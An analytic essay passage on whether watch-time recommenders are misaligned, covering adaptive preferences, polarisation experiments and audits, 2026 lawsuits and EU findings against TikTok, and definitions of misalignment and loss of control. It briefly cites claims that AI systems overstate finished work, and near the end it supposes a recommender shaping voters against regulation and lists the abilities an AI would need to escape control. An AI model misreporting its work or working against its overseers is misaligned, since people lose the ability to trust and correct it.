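The philosopher Jon Elster asked in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good arrangement if the arrangement shaped those wants. His title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has adjusted his wants to what he can get, without choosing to or noticing, and Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. A viewer whose home page stops offering cooking, and who then stops missing it, may have adapted in the same way. The simulated users' tastes changed similarly, moving towards whatever they expected to see.

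Elster didn't think every change of taste is suspect. People can deliberately change what they want, as when someone takes up running in the hope of coming to enjoy it. They can also learn from experience. He suggested that adaptation tends to reverse when the old options return, whereas learning does not. This gives a rough test for the viewer. If her taste for cooking videos returns after a month with plenty of them on her home page, she had adapted to what the recommender offered. If she knows both kinds of video well and still prefers outrage, her new preference may come from learning.

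The test can mislead, because habits also outlast the conditions that formed them, so a taste can persist even if the person has learned nothing. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some of the reduction in social media use lasted after the payments ended. The viewer's case also differs from the fox's in a way that matters for blame, because a long-horizon recommender would choose her videos partly for their effect on her tastes, whereas nobody put the grapes out of reach to change the fox's mind.

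These points favour counting wants that came about by a process the person accepts. Someone who asks for videos to help her enjoy classical music has agreed to the change in advance, so her later enjoyment is a success by any reasonable standard. But the system can also produce the acceptance. Bob, for example, is probably glad to have been converted. Asking people both before and after reduces the problem. If a viewer would have refused a month of outrage beforehand and regrets it afterwards, her high ratings during that month count for little. If she would have refused beforehand but is now glad of it, neither answer obviously overrules the other, so the case stays open. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about how one's own preferences change, so it can't settle such a case either.

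### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

The best experimental evidence on whether any of this happens on real platforms comes from measuring opinions after brief exposure. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants in all, on a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations.

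In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some saw a balanced set of recommendations, with two on each side of the issue. Others saw a slanted set, with three on the same side as the last video and one on the other. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. The researchers surveyed participants about a week before the session and again immediately after it, and scored their policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

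The slant raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12. Picking at random from the slanted sets would have made a difference of about 12 points, so the videos on offer could account for the change without any change in taste. Policy views hardly changed. Most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions, in one of the minimum-wage experiments, were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

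The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommenders lead people to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference to their views.

The studies could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate effect on these two issues is unlikely. A different kind of content might have a larger effect, as hostile posts did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. A recommender could also change users' tastes in video without changing their opinions. The viewer in the example could come to love angry videos about the minimum wage without changing her mind about the policy, and the operator would gain just as much.

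### Audits with automated accounts

Researchers can study what a recommender offers over longer sequences by running automated accounts that watch videos according to a script.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 such accounts on videos from one part of the political spectrum and then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. The first recommendation on the home page usually matched the account's politics. It was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing accounts and very left-wing for 58.0% of the very left-wing ones. But the videos barely became more extreme as the accounts followed the recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing accounts and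 from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right-wing ones. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic supplied at most 2.5% of recommendations, though over 32% of the accounts were recommended at least one video from these channels.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used real people's viewing histories to test how recommendations affect what people watch. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos that one person had watched. One account then kept copying that person, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right material. When an account switched to moderate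 videos, far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page.

How strongly TikTok's feed adapts to a user's interests depends on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts with fixed interests for 10 to 16 days, most of them in September 2025. The feed adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to one in vaccines, climate change or a flat Earth. The exception was American politics, where the feed drifted towards left-leaning videos. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* had found a skew towards Republican videos, so any claim about which way TikTok pushes people would soon be out of date.

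These audits are evidence against the claim that recommenders push everyone toward extremes. But they can't show whether a recommender changes tastes, because automated accounts have no tastes to change. An account programmed to choose cooking videos will still choose them after a year of recommendations meant to provoke outrage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat what a real person later watched as that person's own preference. If years of recommendations had helped form that preference, their method would still attribute it to the person rather than the recommender.

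### Years of use

An effect too small to detect in half an hour could matter over years. If each session moved a viewer's opinion by 0.001 on Liu and colleagues' scale, their study could not have detected it, but 100 sessions would add up to 0.1 if none of the change faded. But the effects of persuasion often fade, and other influences push opinions in other directions. Liu and colleagues say their design does not address exposure over months or years, or small groups who are unusually susceptible.

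Evidence on longer-term effects is thin. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasted three months and found no detectable effect of the ranked feed on political attitudes, while seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted some opinions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that tracked real viewing over many months and found that people did not, on average, move toward more radical videos. This is some evidence against effects that build up steadily, at least for extreme politics on YouTube. But the average could stay flat even if a few people changed a great deal, and most of the people studied had used YouTube for years before anyone started recording what they watched.

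No experiment has randomly assigned people to spend several years with or without a recommender. Such an experiment would be hard to run, because people would drop out or find the videos elsewhere and the platform would keep changing its software. The existing evidence makes fast, general radicalisation by YouTube's recent recommender unlikely, but slow changes in taste remain almost untested. The most relevant sign of such a change is the lasting reduction in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. It concerns how much people want to use these apps, the preference most relevant to a recommender that maximises watch time.

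Denton and colleagues, who write mainly about chatbots, want developers to look beyond immediate satisfaction because repeated use changes how people think and relate to others. For a recommender, looking further ahead helps only if the objective is good. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon lets the system take some harms into account, such as the trust lost to clickbait, but also gives it time to influence users in slower ways and makes more of those ways worthwhile. A recommender that planned over years to maximise watch time would make the problem Russell describes worse.

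### Operators and societies change too

An operator's goal of having satisfied viewers is ambiguous in the same way. The operator can give viewers what they already want or change them so that they are easier to satisfy, and its surveys would show high ratings either way. If it meant to do the first and its recommender does the second, the recommender is misaligned, but the operator will notice only if it kept a record of what viewers wanted before. The operator's own wants can also change. For instance, excellent engagement figures might lead Mark, the dismayed operator in Korinek and Balwit's example, to mind the polarisation less.

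A recommender can come to meet a standard of societal welfare by changing what people want. If the standard is the sum of people's welfare, a company could raise the total by using its recommender to make people easier to please. Korinek and Balwit's standard of near-universal agreement has a similar weakness. If a recommender persuaded nearly everyone that a harm was acceptable, it would no longer be misaligned by that standard, even though the harm continued. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the changing preferences of a whole society. That would raise the same choice between initial, current and final wants, but there would be nobody outside the affected group to consult. A society can partly protect itself by writing down its standards before the recommender changes them.

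## What courts and regulators have measured recommenders against

Laws rarely mention alignment, but a court or regulator that faults a platform has to hold it to some standard. In 2026, American jurors and European regulators objected to how platforms keep people watching. None of their cases concerned a pure watch-time recommender, and most concerned children, but the legal tests fit some of the four benchmarks much better than others.

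### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman identified in court filings as KGM. She alleged that using the two platforms from a young age had led to addictive use and contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia (obsessive worry about one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial.

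CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* lists two main allegations, negligence and failure to warn. To award punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, the jurors also had to find "malice, oppression or fraud".

| Finding | What it depends on | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the company failed to take reasonable care and so harmed the user | The user's well-being |
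| Failure to warn | Whether the company knew of a danger and told users too little about it | Reflective interest, as far as this requires informed users |
| Malice, oppression or fraud | What the company knew and intended | Operator intent, as a measure of blame |

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages in the same proportions, bringing Meta's total to $4.2 million and Google's to $1.8 million. The jurors deliberated for nine days, and a majority, but not all, voted against both companies.

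Under negligence law, a company must take reasonable care to prevent harm it could have foreseen. In Gabriel's list, this standard is closest to a person's interests or well-being. KGM testified that likes and notifications gave her an emotional "rush" that kept her on her phone. A claim that the apps had injured her could be true even if, as a defender of revealed preference could say, she was getting what she wanted.

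The test is also narrower than reflective interest. A viewer who stays up until two in the morning and merely wishes she had slept has no injury to sue over. Even an injured user has to show that the company was careless. The law compares the feed with what a reasonably careful company would have delivered, so a recommender can fall far short of the best feasible feed without the company being negligent.

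The standard in a failure-to-warn claim is closer to users' reflective interests, because a warning gives people facts they need to make up their own minds. A warning helps much less with self-control, because someone who already knows that she will watch for longer than she intends learns nothing from it.

The malice finding concerns the company's state of mind. Under California's civil code, malice includes conduct intended to injure and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the system built by Korinek and Balwit's engineer, Mark, had injured a user instead of polarising a country, he could be negligent whether or not he knew of the danger, as long as a careful engineer would have foreseen the injury. He could have consciously disregarded the danger only if he had learned of it and carried on.

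Misalignment with the operator's intent helps a company accused of malice, because the company can then say that it never wanted the harmful result. YouTube's published aim of long-term satisfaction could support such a defence, but good intentions are not a defence to a claim of negligence. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury concluded that the companies had deliberately built addictive apps and that their executives knew it.

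Google replied that the verdict misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and not a social media site. The distinction matters little here, because a watch-time recommender could keep a child watching on either. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. This is a stronger argument, since nobody could observe KGM growing up without Instagram. But the jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, even if other causes contributed.

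### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. KGM's lawyers therefore focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which gives a feed no end. They argued that these features could make people use platforms for longer and less intentionally, according to AP (2026). Kleinberg and colleagues model much the same problem, in which a session continues after the user's interest has ended.

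Choosing which video to show next is a design decision, but its effects depend on what is in the video. Plaintiffs therefore have an easier time challenging how long people watch than what they watch. If a recommender keeps a teenager up for three hours, her lawyers can blame the design, but if it shows her hundreds of videos about dieting, the company can reply that the harm came from the videos, which other people made.

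Two rulings from 2023 let lawsuits over social media "addiction" proceed despite Section 230. In Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024), a critic of the lawsuits strongly disagrees with both rulings and wonders whether they will survive an appeal. If they don't, the companies could win without any court deciding that their apps were harmless.

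Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and also refused a new trial. Meta and YouTube each filed a notice of appeal in July. The notices only start what can be a lengthy process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and the companies will make their full arguments in later filings. The outcome could affect thousands of similar lawsuits.

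Plaintiffs who don't use the apps have had less success. School districts joined the California litigation, alleging that students' addiction to social media had imposed costs on the districts, including for mental health services. Such costs are an externality. The state court dismissed the districts' claims in 2024. According to *Technology & Marketing Law Blog*, the judge relied on several legal theories, including Section 230 and the economic loss doctrine, which generally prevents people from suing in negligence over purely financial losses.

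That ruling was open to appeal, and the districts had also sued in federal court. But the ruling shows why private lawsuits are a weak way to enforce a benchmark of societal welfare. If everyone indirectly harmed by an app could sue, the company's liability would have no clear limit, so courts tend to restrict claims to people the company harmed more directly.

### The states' case in Oakland

State governments can sue on behalf of the public. In 2023 a bipartisan group of states brought cases against Meta that were combined in a federal court in Oakland, California. The states alleged that Meta designed features to exploit teenagers' vulnerabilities and maximise engagement, played down its own research on the harm, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*, a law scholar's article in DT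 Next, reports that California's lawyer summarised the case with the verbs "hook", "hold", "harvest" and "hide".

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reported that in opening statements on 18 August 2026, the states' lawyer accused Meta of putting profits before safety, while Meta called its safety practices best in class. The two sides announced a settlement eight days later.

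Sources differ slightly on the settlement's size. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) counts the claims of 47 states. *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) counts 29 states in the case itself and puts the maximum payment at $16.68 billion. Meta denied wrongdoing. The agreement sets no legal precedent, and it still needed Gonzalez Rogers's approval when the parties announced it.

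The most informative part is the list of changes for users under 18 in the participating states. *DT Next* describes these, among others:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- no access to the apps between midnight and 6 a.m.
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling
- the option of a feed with no personalised ranking
- the ability to turn autoplay off.

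The last two changes let teenagers state a choice and have it take effect. The prompts give teenagers a chance to reconsider whether to continue. The time limit and the night-time block go further, because they apply even to a teenager who has thought carefully and wants to continue. None of these five changes alters what the personalised ranking maximises, so a watch-time recommender could operate under all of them, with fewer minutes of viewing available to it.

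The word "hide" in the states' summary refers to a different standard from the rest. Consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving the public, so a court compares what a company said with what it did or knew, and doesn't have to decide what users would want on reflection. On 25 September 2026, a New Mexico jury applied this standard to Facebook's statements about privacy and found over 43 million violations of state law, according to ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026). The same jury found that the state had not proved its claim that Facebook lied about removing harmful content.

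The test for deception compares a company's conduct with its public statements, so it matches none of the four benchmarks. A company that openly said it maximised only watch time would pass, even if its users regretted all the time they spent watching. If a company publicly promised to serve its viewers' satisfaction but its recommender served only watch time, the promise could become evidence against it.

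### The Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators can act without showing that an app injured a particular person. The Act places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks their services create, including through the design of their recommenders. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. They must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

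The list of risks makes the Act the closest of these laws to the benchmark of societal welfare, but it doesn't require a platform to maximise that welfare or even to stop every harm. As under negligence law, a company can comply while its feed still does some damage, provided it has assessed the risks diligently and taken reasonable measures against them.

Article 34 also changes the incentive to investigate. Under American law, a company that studies the harm its product causes creates records that a jury may treat as proof that it knew. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own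 life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A control group helps a company learn whether such a change works, but it also creates a record that the company withheld the change from some users. A company that never investigated could at least plead ignorance in an American court, but under Article 34 failing to investigate is itself a breach.

### TikTok and "autopilot mode"

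The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. It issued its first findings about how TikTok holds users' attention on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

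This is close to a complaint that impulsive scrolling goes against users' reflective interests. The Commission also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. More of either would raise an engagement metric. To the Commission, the existing time-management tools seemed ineffective because users could easily dismiss them, and parental controls seemed ineffective because they took time and skill to set up. It proposed adding screen-time breaks, phasing out infinite scroll and changing the recommender.

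A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means.

### Viewing time against "not interested"

The Commission's second set of preliminary findings, on 6 November 2026, bears more directly on watch-time recommenders than any of the American cases. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission says this "rabbit hole effect" can damage mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission found fault under both Articles 34 and 35.

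Martin reports that officials told journalists they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Their example was "what I eat in a day" videos, which may be harmless individually but become damaging when a user watches hundreds of them. A satisfaction survey about each video would not detect this harm, because it comes from the sequence of videos.

The Commission also objected to how TikTok weights different signals. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices to see less of something. Suppose a feed ranks videos by the seconds it expects a user to watch, minus a penalty for subjects she has rejected. She has rejected weight-loss videos, but she typically watches them for 30 seconds and anything else for 20. If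 the penalty is less than 10 seconds, the feed will still rank weight-loss videos first.

| After she presses "not interested" | Score of a weight-loss video | Score of other videos | What the feed shows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | 25 | 20 | Weight loss |
| Penalty of 12 | 18 | 20 | Other videos |
| Penalty of 12 that has faded to 6 | 24 | 20 | Weight loss |

The last row would produce the pattern officials described to Martin, in which the button stops working after a while. One official said that pressing it should have real meaning and that the platform shouldn't simply return to its old recommendations, according to 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico's coverage. A regulator now treats this benchmark of stated choice as part of a legal duty.

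The Commission's suggested remedies include relying more on explicit preferences, making controls easier to find and use, and disabling viewing time as a signal. Disabling viewing time would come close to outlawing the watch-time maximiser, because a recommender that can't use viewing time can't learn to predict it. It might also discard useful information, since Milli, Belli and Hardt found that lingering on a tweet can be good evidence of value. A less drastic rule would let the platform keep using viewing time but require that a user's explicit rejection override it. That rule would not help distressed users who keep watching without rejecting anything, and they are presumably among those the Commission most wants to protect.

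The Commission relied on TikTok's internal documents and data, and on an analysis of about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm and that they keep their testing methods secret so platforms can't game them. That is a good reason, given Goodhart's law, but the secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests were sound.

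TikTok rejected the findings. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

The Act already gives TikTok's users a feed without personalisation, and only 0.2% of them choose it, according to a Commission official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). TikTok could also argue that this reveals a preference for the personalised feed. But the personalised feed is the default, and many users may not know that there is another. The figure is also little evidence of whether users would want the feed that the Commission has in mind, which would still be personalised but would follow what they say they want.

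Both sets of findings are accusations on which the Commission has not yet made a decision. TikTok may inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok can also offer binding changes, as it did to close a case on advertising transparency in December 2025. The November findings were the Commission's fifth accusation against TikTok under the Act, and it had not yet imposed a fine.

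The Act's duties extend to elections and public debate, but the Commission has so far built its case mainly on harm to users. *Világgazdaság* reports that when a journalist asked about radicalisation, an official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. The experiments on feeds and political hostility support that judgement.

### From minors to adults

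Much of the American litigation depends on the plaintiffs' youth. The Los Angeles case was about apps that exploit developing brains and companies that failed to warn of risks to minors. The design changes in the Oakland settlement apply only to people under 18. An adult who brought the same claims would have a harder time, because Meta or YouTube could argue that she understood the risk and chose to take it, and a court could reduce her damages for her own carelessness.

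The underlying problem doesn't end at 18, since Allcott and colleagues found their evidence of self-control problems among adults. But unwanted use is not an injury, and the objection that limits are paternalistic is much stronger for adults. A limit that only a parent can lift has no acceptable equivalent for a 40-year-old, but she could set her own limit and have the app make it slightly tiresome to remove.

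Two of the legal standards extend more easily to adults. The ban on deceiving users protects adults as well as children, and the New Mexico verdict on privacy concerned statements that affected the state's whole population. The Digital Services Act also protects users of every age. Both sets of findings on TikTok mention vulnerable adults alongside minors, and disabling viewing time as a signal in the "For You" feed would change the feed for every user. Isola notes that the November findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

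European regulators have been bolder about children than about adults. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. A specific prohibition is easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce risk, which is the only rule that applies for adults.

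These standards give an ordinary adult viewer little protection. If she watches until two in the morning, knows that the app encourages this, suffers no injury and regrets it the next day, she has no obvious claim in an American court. Under the Digital Services Act, her regret would count only if the Commission could show that evenings like hers add up to a serious risk to people's well-being.

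## What the word misalignment should cover, and whether such a system is out of control

A court would judge this viewer's complaint in legal terms, such as negligence and systemic risk, and would never have to decide whether the recommender is misaligned. Researchers and executives do use the word, but in different ways. Some reserve it for systems that fail their operators, some apply it to any system that works against people, and some use it only when they name the party, as in "misaligned with its users". A definition can't be wrong, but the choice of one affects where people look for the fault and whom they ask to fix it.

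### Failing the operator

The narrow use is common among people who work on AI safety. Redwood Research's blog post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that many people, especially at AI companies, think current systems are aligned because they genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do. The writer disagrees, saying that AI systems often oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. Both sides judge the system by the job somebody gave it. By that test, and in Korinek and Balwit's sense of direct alignment, a recommender that maximises watch time for a company that wants watch time is aligned.

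The problems people see in the recommender then need other names. There is a conflict of interest if the company profits from viewing that its users regret, and a failure of governance if the harm falls on people who don't use the app and no law limits that harm.

Suppose managers read an internal study showing that viewers regret a third of their late-night sessions, but leave the recommender's objective unchanged. Under the narrow use of "misalignment", the blame falls on the managers, which seems right. This use also suggests the usual remedies for conflicts of interest, such as requiring the company to disclose what its feed maximises.

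But the comparison with an ordinary conflict of interest hides how much the software does itself. A salesman on commission knows which customer he is misleading, whereas no manager picked the video that kept this viewer up or knows that she has been trying to stop. Disclosure may not help her much. Kristina Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that people who fully understand how a feed holds their attention are still not protected from it.

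### Working against people

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word in the broad sense when he tweeted that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs". He returned to the idea in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the algorithms behind social media feeds clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preference. The blogger thezvi quotes and criticises the essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*.

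That is a complaint about users' reflective interests, but in the same sentence Altman describes an aligned system as one that acts towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", which is a standard for society. Thezvi notices this gap, saying that the feeds are clearly aligned to the companies that run them and asking whether a feed that followed a user's true preferences would count as aligned if it was so good that it encouraged too much use.

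The broad use of "misaligned" doesn't distinguish a feed that serves its users badly from one that serves them well but leaves everybody worse off. This matters because an engineer who hears that a feed is misaligned with people will probably try to improve it for its users. That would not help the students who wished that nobody used TikTok, and could make it harder for them to leave.

Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster whom thezvi quotes, had another objection to Altman's example. He worries most that nobody will be able to align a superintelligent system with any goal at all, and he thinks feeds give the wrong impression of this problem. Engineers can already give a recommender a different objective and expect it to pursue that one. Someone who learned about alignment from feeds might conclude that it only requires choosing better goals.

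### Functional misalignment

The psychologist William Brady and colleagues gave the broad use of "misalignment" a more exact form in a 2023 paper on how algorithms affect social learning, and one of them summarised it in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*. They describe a "functional misalignment" between social learning, which serves to support cooperation and problem-solving, and the algorithm, which serves to increase engagement. People have a bias towards learning from prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information. This was useful in our evolutionary past because copying successful people was efficient and noticing who broke moral rules helped communities cooperate. Platforms amplify the same kinds of information because they hold attention, but people can fake prestige online, and a feed full of moral accusations produces conflict.

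Lerman extends the term to any structural mismatch between what an algorithm optimises and what people "want, need or value", and stresses that the systems perform as designed. In her account, a model trained on behaviour mostly learns people's quick, emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and more predictable than their considered judgements. As the model retrains on people's responses, small early differences grow into large ones.

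She illustrates this growth with MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs dominated, and their popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site. A song's quality, as measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of its success. Nobody had an interest in promoting bad songs, so "conflict of interest" would be the wrong description.

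Her account implies that neither better predictions nor more records of the same behaviour will help a system that maximises the wrong thing, which is true of the watch-time maximiser. Lerman also claims that a company can't protect values such as stable preferences by adding terms to an engagement objective, and that society needs limits on the feedback loop itself. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues is evidence against that first claim, because adding a penalty for shifting users' tastes worked, although it reduced engagement by 30%.

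Such a wide definition also makes it easy to assume harm that nobody has demonstrated. A feed that optimises clicks may count as functionally misaligned before anyone has checked whether its users are worse off. Lerman attributes both political polarisation and distress among adolescents to functional misalignment, while acknowledging that researchers still debate whether social media causes the distress. The Scientific American essay calls the question of whether amplification leads to polarisation offline "hotly contested".

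### Naming the party

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with "the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". The "or" means that conflict with any one of these parties is enough. All four feeds in the invented evening would be misaligned on this wording, since each fell short for at least one party. The relative use of "misaligned" keeps the list of parties but requires speakers to say which one they mean.

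The European Commission's finding that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than the "not interested" button shows why it helps to name the benchmark. A critic who says only that TikTok's feed is misaligned could be talking about mental health, politics or revenue. If she says that it is misaligned with what its users say they want, anyone can see what evidence would settle the question (what the feed shows after people press the button) and what would fix the problem (giving the button more weight). The earlier table of remedies depended on naming the benchmark.

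Other people can restate their claims in these terms without losing anything. Lifland fears a system misaligned with everyone, including the people who built it. Altman complains that feeds are misaligned with their users' long-term preferences, and thezvi replies that they are aligned with their operators. These positions are all compatible, although the first two seemed to conflict over what "misaligned" means.

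The relative use also has a weakness, because it doesn't show whose interests matter more. "Aligned with its operator and misaligned with its users" suggests that the two count equally, though most people would say that a company's wish for more minutes matters less than its viewers' sleep. "Its users" can also hide differences among them, so the speaker sometimes has to specify which users, and whether the standard is what they say they want or what they would want on reflection. These details make sentences longer, but they let people check the claim.

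### Several parties at once

Naming one party at a time might obscure that a system should serve several at once. Stray and colleagues' definition of recommender alignment covers users, designers and society together. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel and others, considers the assistant itself, its user, its developer and society, and treats an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. On this view, a recommender that maximises watch time for its operator and gives its viewers very little is misaligned without qualification.

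When no feed is best for everyone, the word "disproportionately" allows for trade-offs, but somebody still has to decide what proportion is fair. Stray and colleagues leave open how to resolve competing demands, but point to an experiment in letting the parties decide for themselves. A non-profit that used volunteers to deliver food needed a rule for matching donations with recipients. Drivers, donors, recipients and employees each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on their behalf. The designers reported that the resulting algorithm distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer.

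The service used a Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and higher-ranked options earn more points. With four feeds, a voter's first choice gets 3 points and the last gets none. In the count below for the invented evening, the operator ranks the feeds by minutes watched, the viewer by reflective value, and other people by the effect on them.

| Feed | Operator | Viewer | Other people | Total |
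|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cliffhangers) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B (pranks) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C (documentary) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D (comedy and first aid) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Feed D wins, but if other people had no vote, all four feeds would tie on 3 points, because the operator and the viewer rank them in opposite orders. If the operator had three votes and the others one each, feed A would win by 10 points to D's 8. The vote can settle the conflict only after someone has decided who votes and how much each vote counts.

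A non-profit had every reason to hold such a vote and accept the result. A company that would lose half its viewing time, as the operator would by switching from A to D, has no reason to do so unless someone forces it. The several-parties view describes well what a recommender ought to achieve, but when the parties disagree, it leaves the problem to governance, as the narrow use does.

### Outside anyone's control

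Published definitions of loss of control mostly describe something more drastic than a recommender that people find harmful, which they often call out of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A video recommender isn't general-purpose AI, so strictly the definition doesn't apply to it. Even if it did, the recommender wouldn't meet it, because the definition requires that no one control the system, and the operator controls the recommender.

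A code of practice under the EU's AI Act uses a more practical test, which is whether humans have lost the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). YouTube directed its recommender towards clicks, then watch time, then satisfaction, and modified it more than 30 times to reduce viewing of borderline videos. Meta switched off the ranked feed for some users in 2020. The software did nothing to prevent any of these changes.

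*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions of loss of control and found them too diverse to combine into one. They differ, for instance, on whether people could regain control. The EU code leaves this possible, while several others rule it out or make it doubtful. This disagreement doesn't matter for a recommender whose operator never lost control.

The *International AI Safety Report* lists abilities a system would need to escape control, including evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and blocking countermeasures. A recommender can only choose videos. In theory, the policy that maximizes watch time over many years might include showing videos that turn voters against regulation, since a legal limit on viewing would reduce watch time. A real recommender probably could not learn such a policy, because laws of this kind are far too rare to form a pattern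 in its data.

### Whose control, and over what?

A wider definition gives a different answer. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They insist on specifying who is in control and at what level, much as the relative use of "misalignment" requires naming a party. On their definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. One of their examples is a recommender that radicalises users, who then replace productive goals with unproductive ones.

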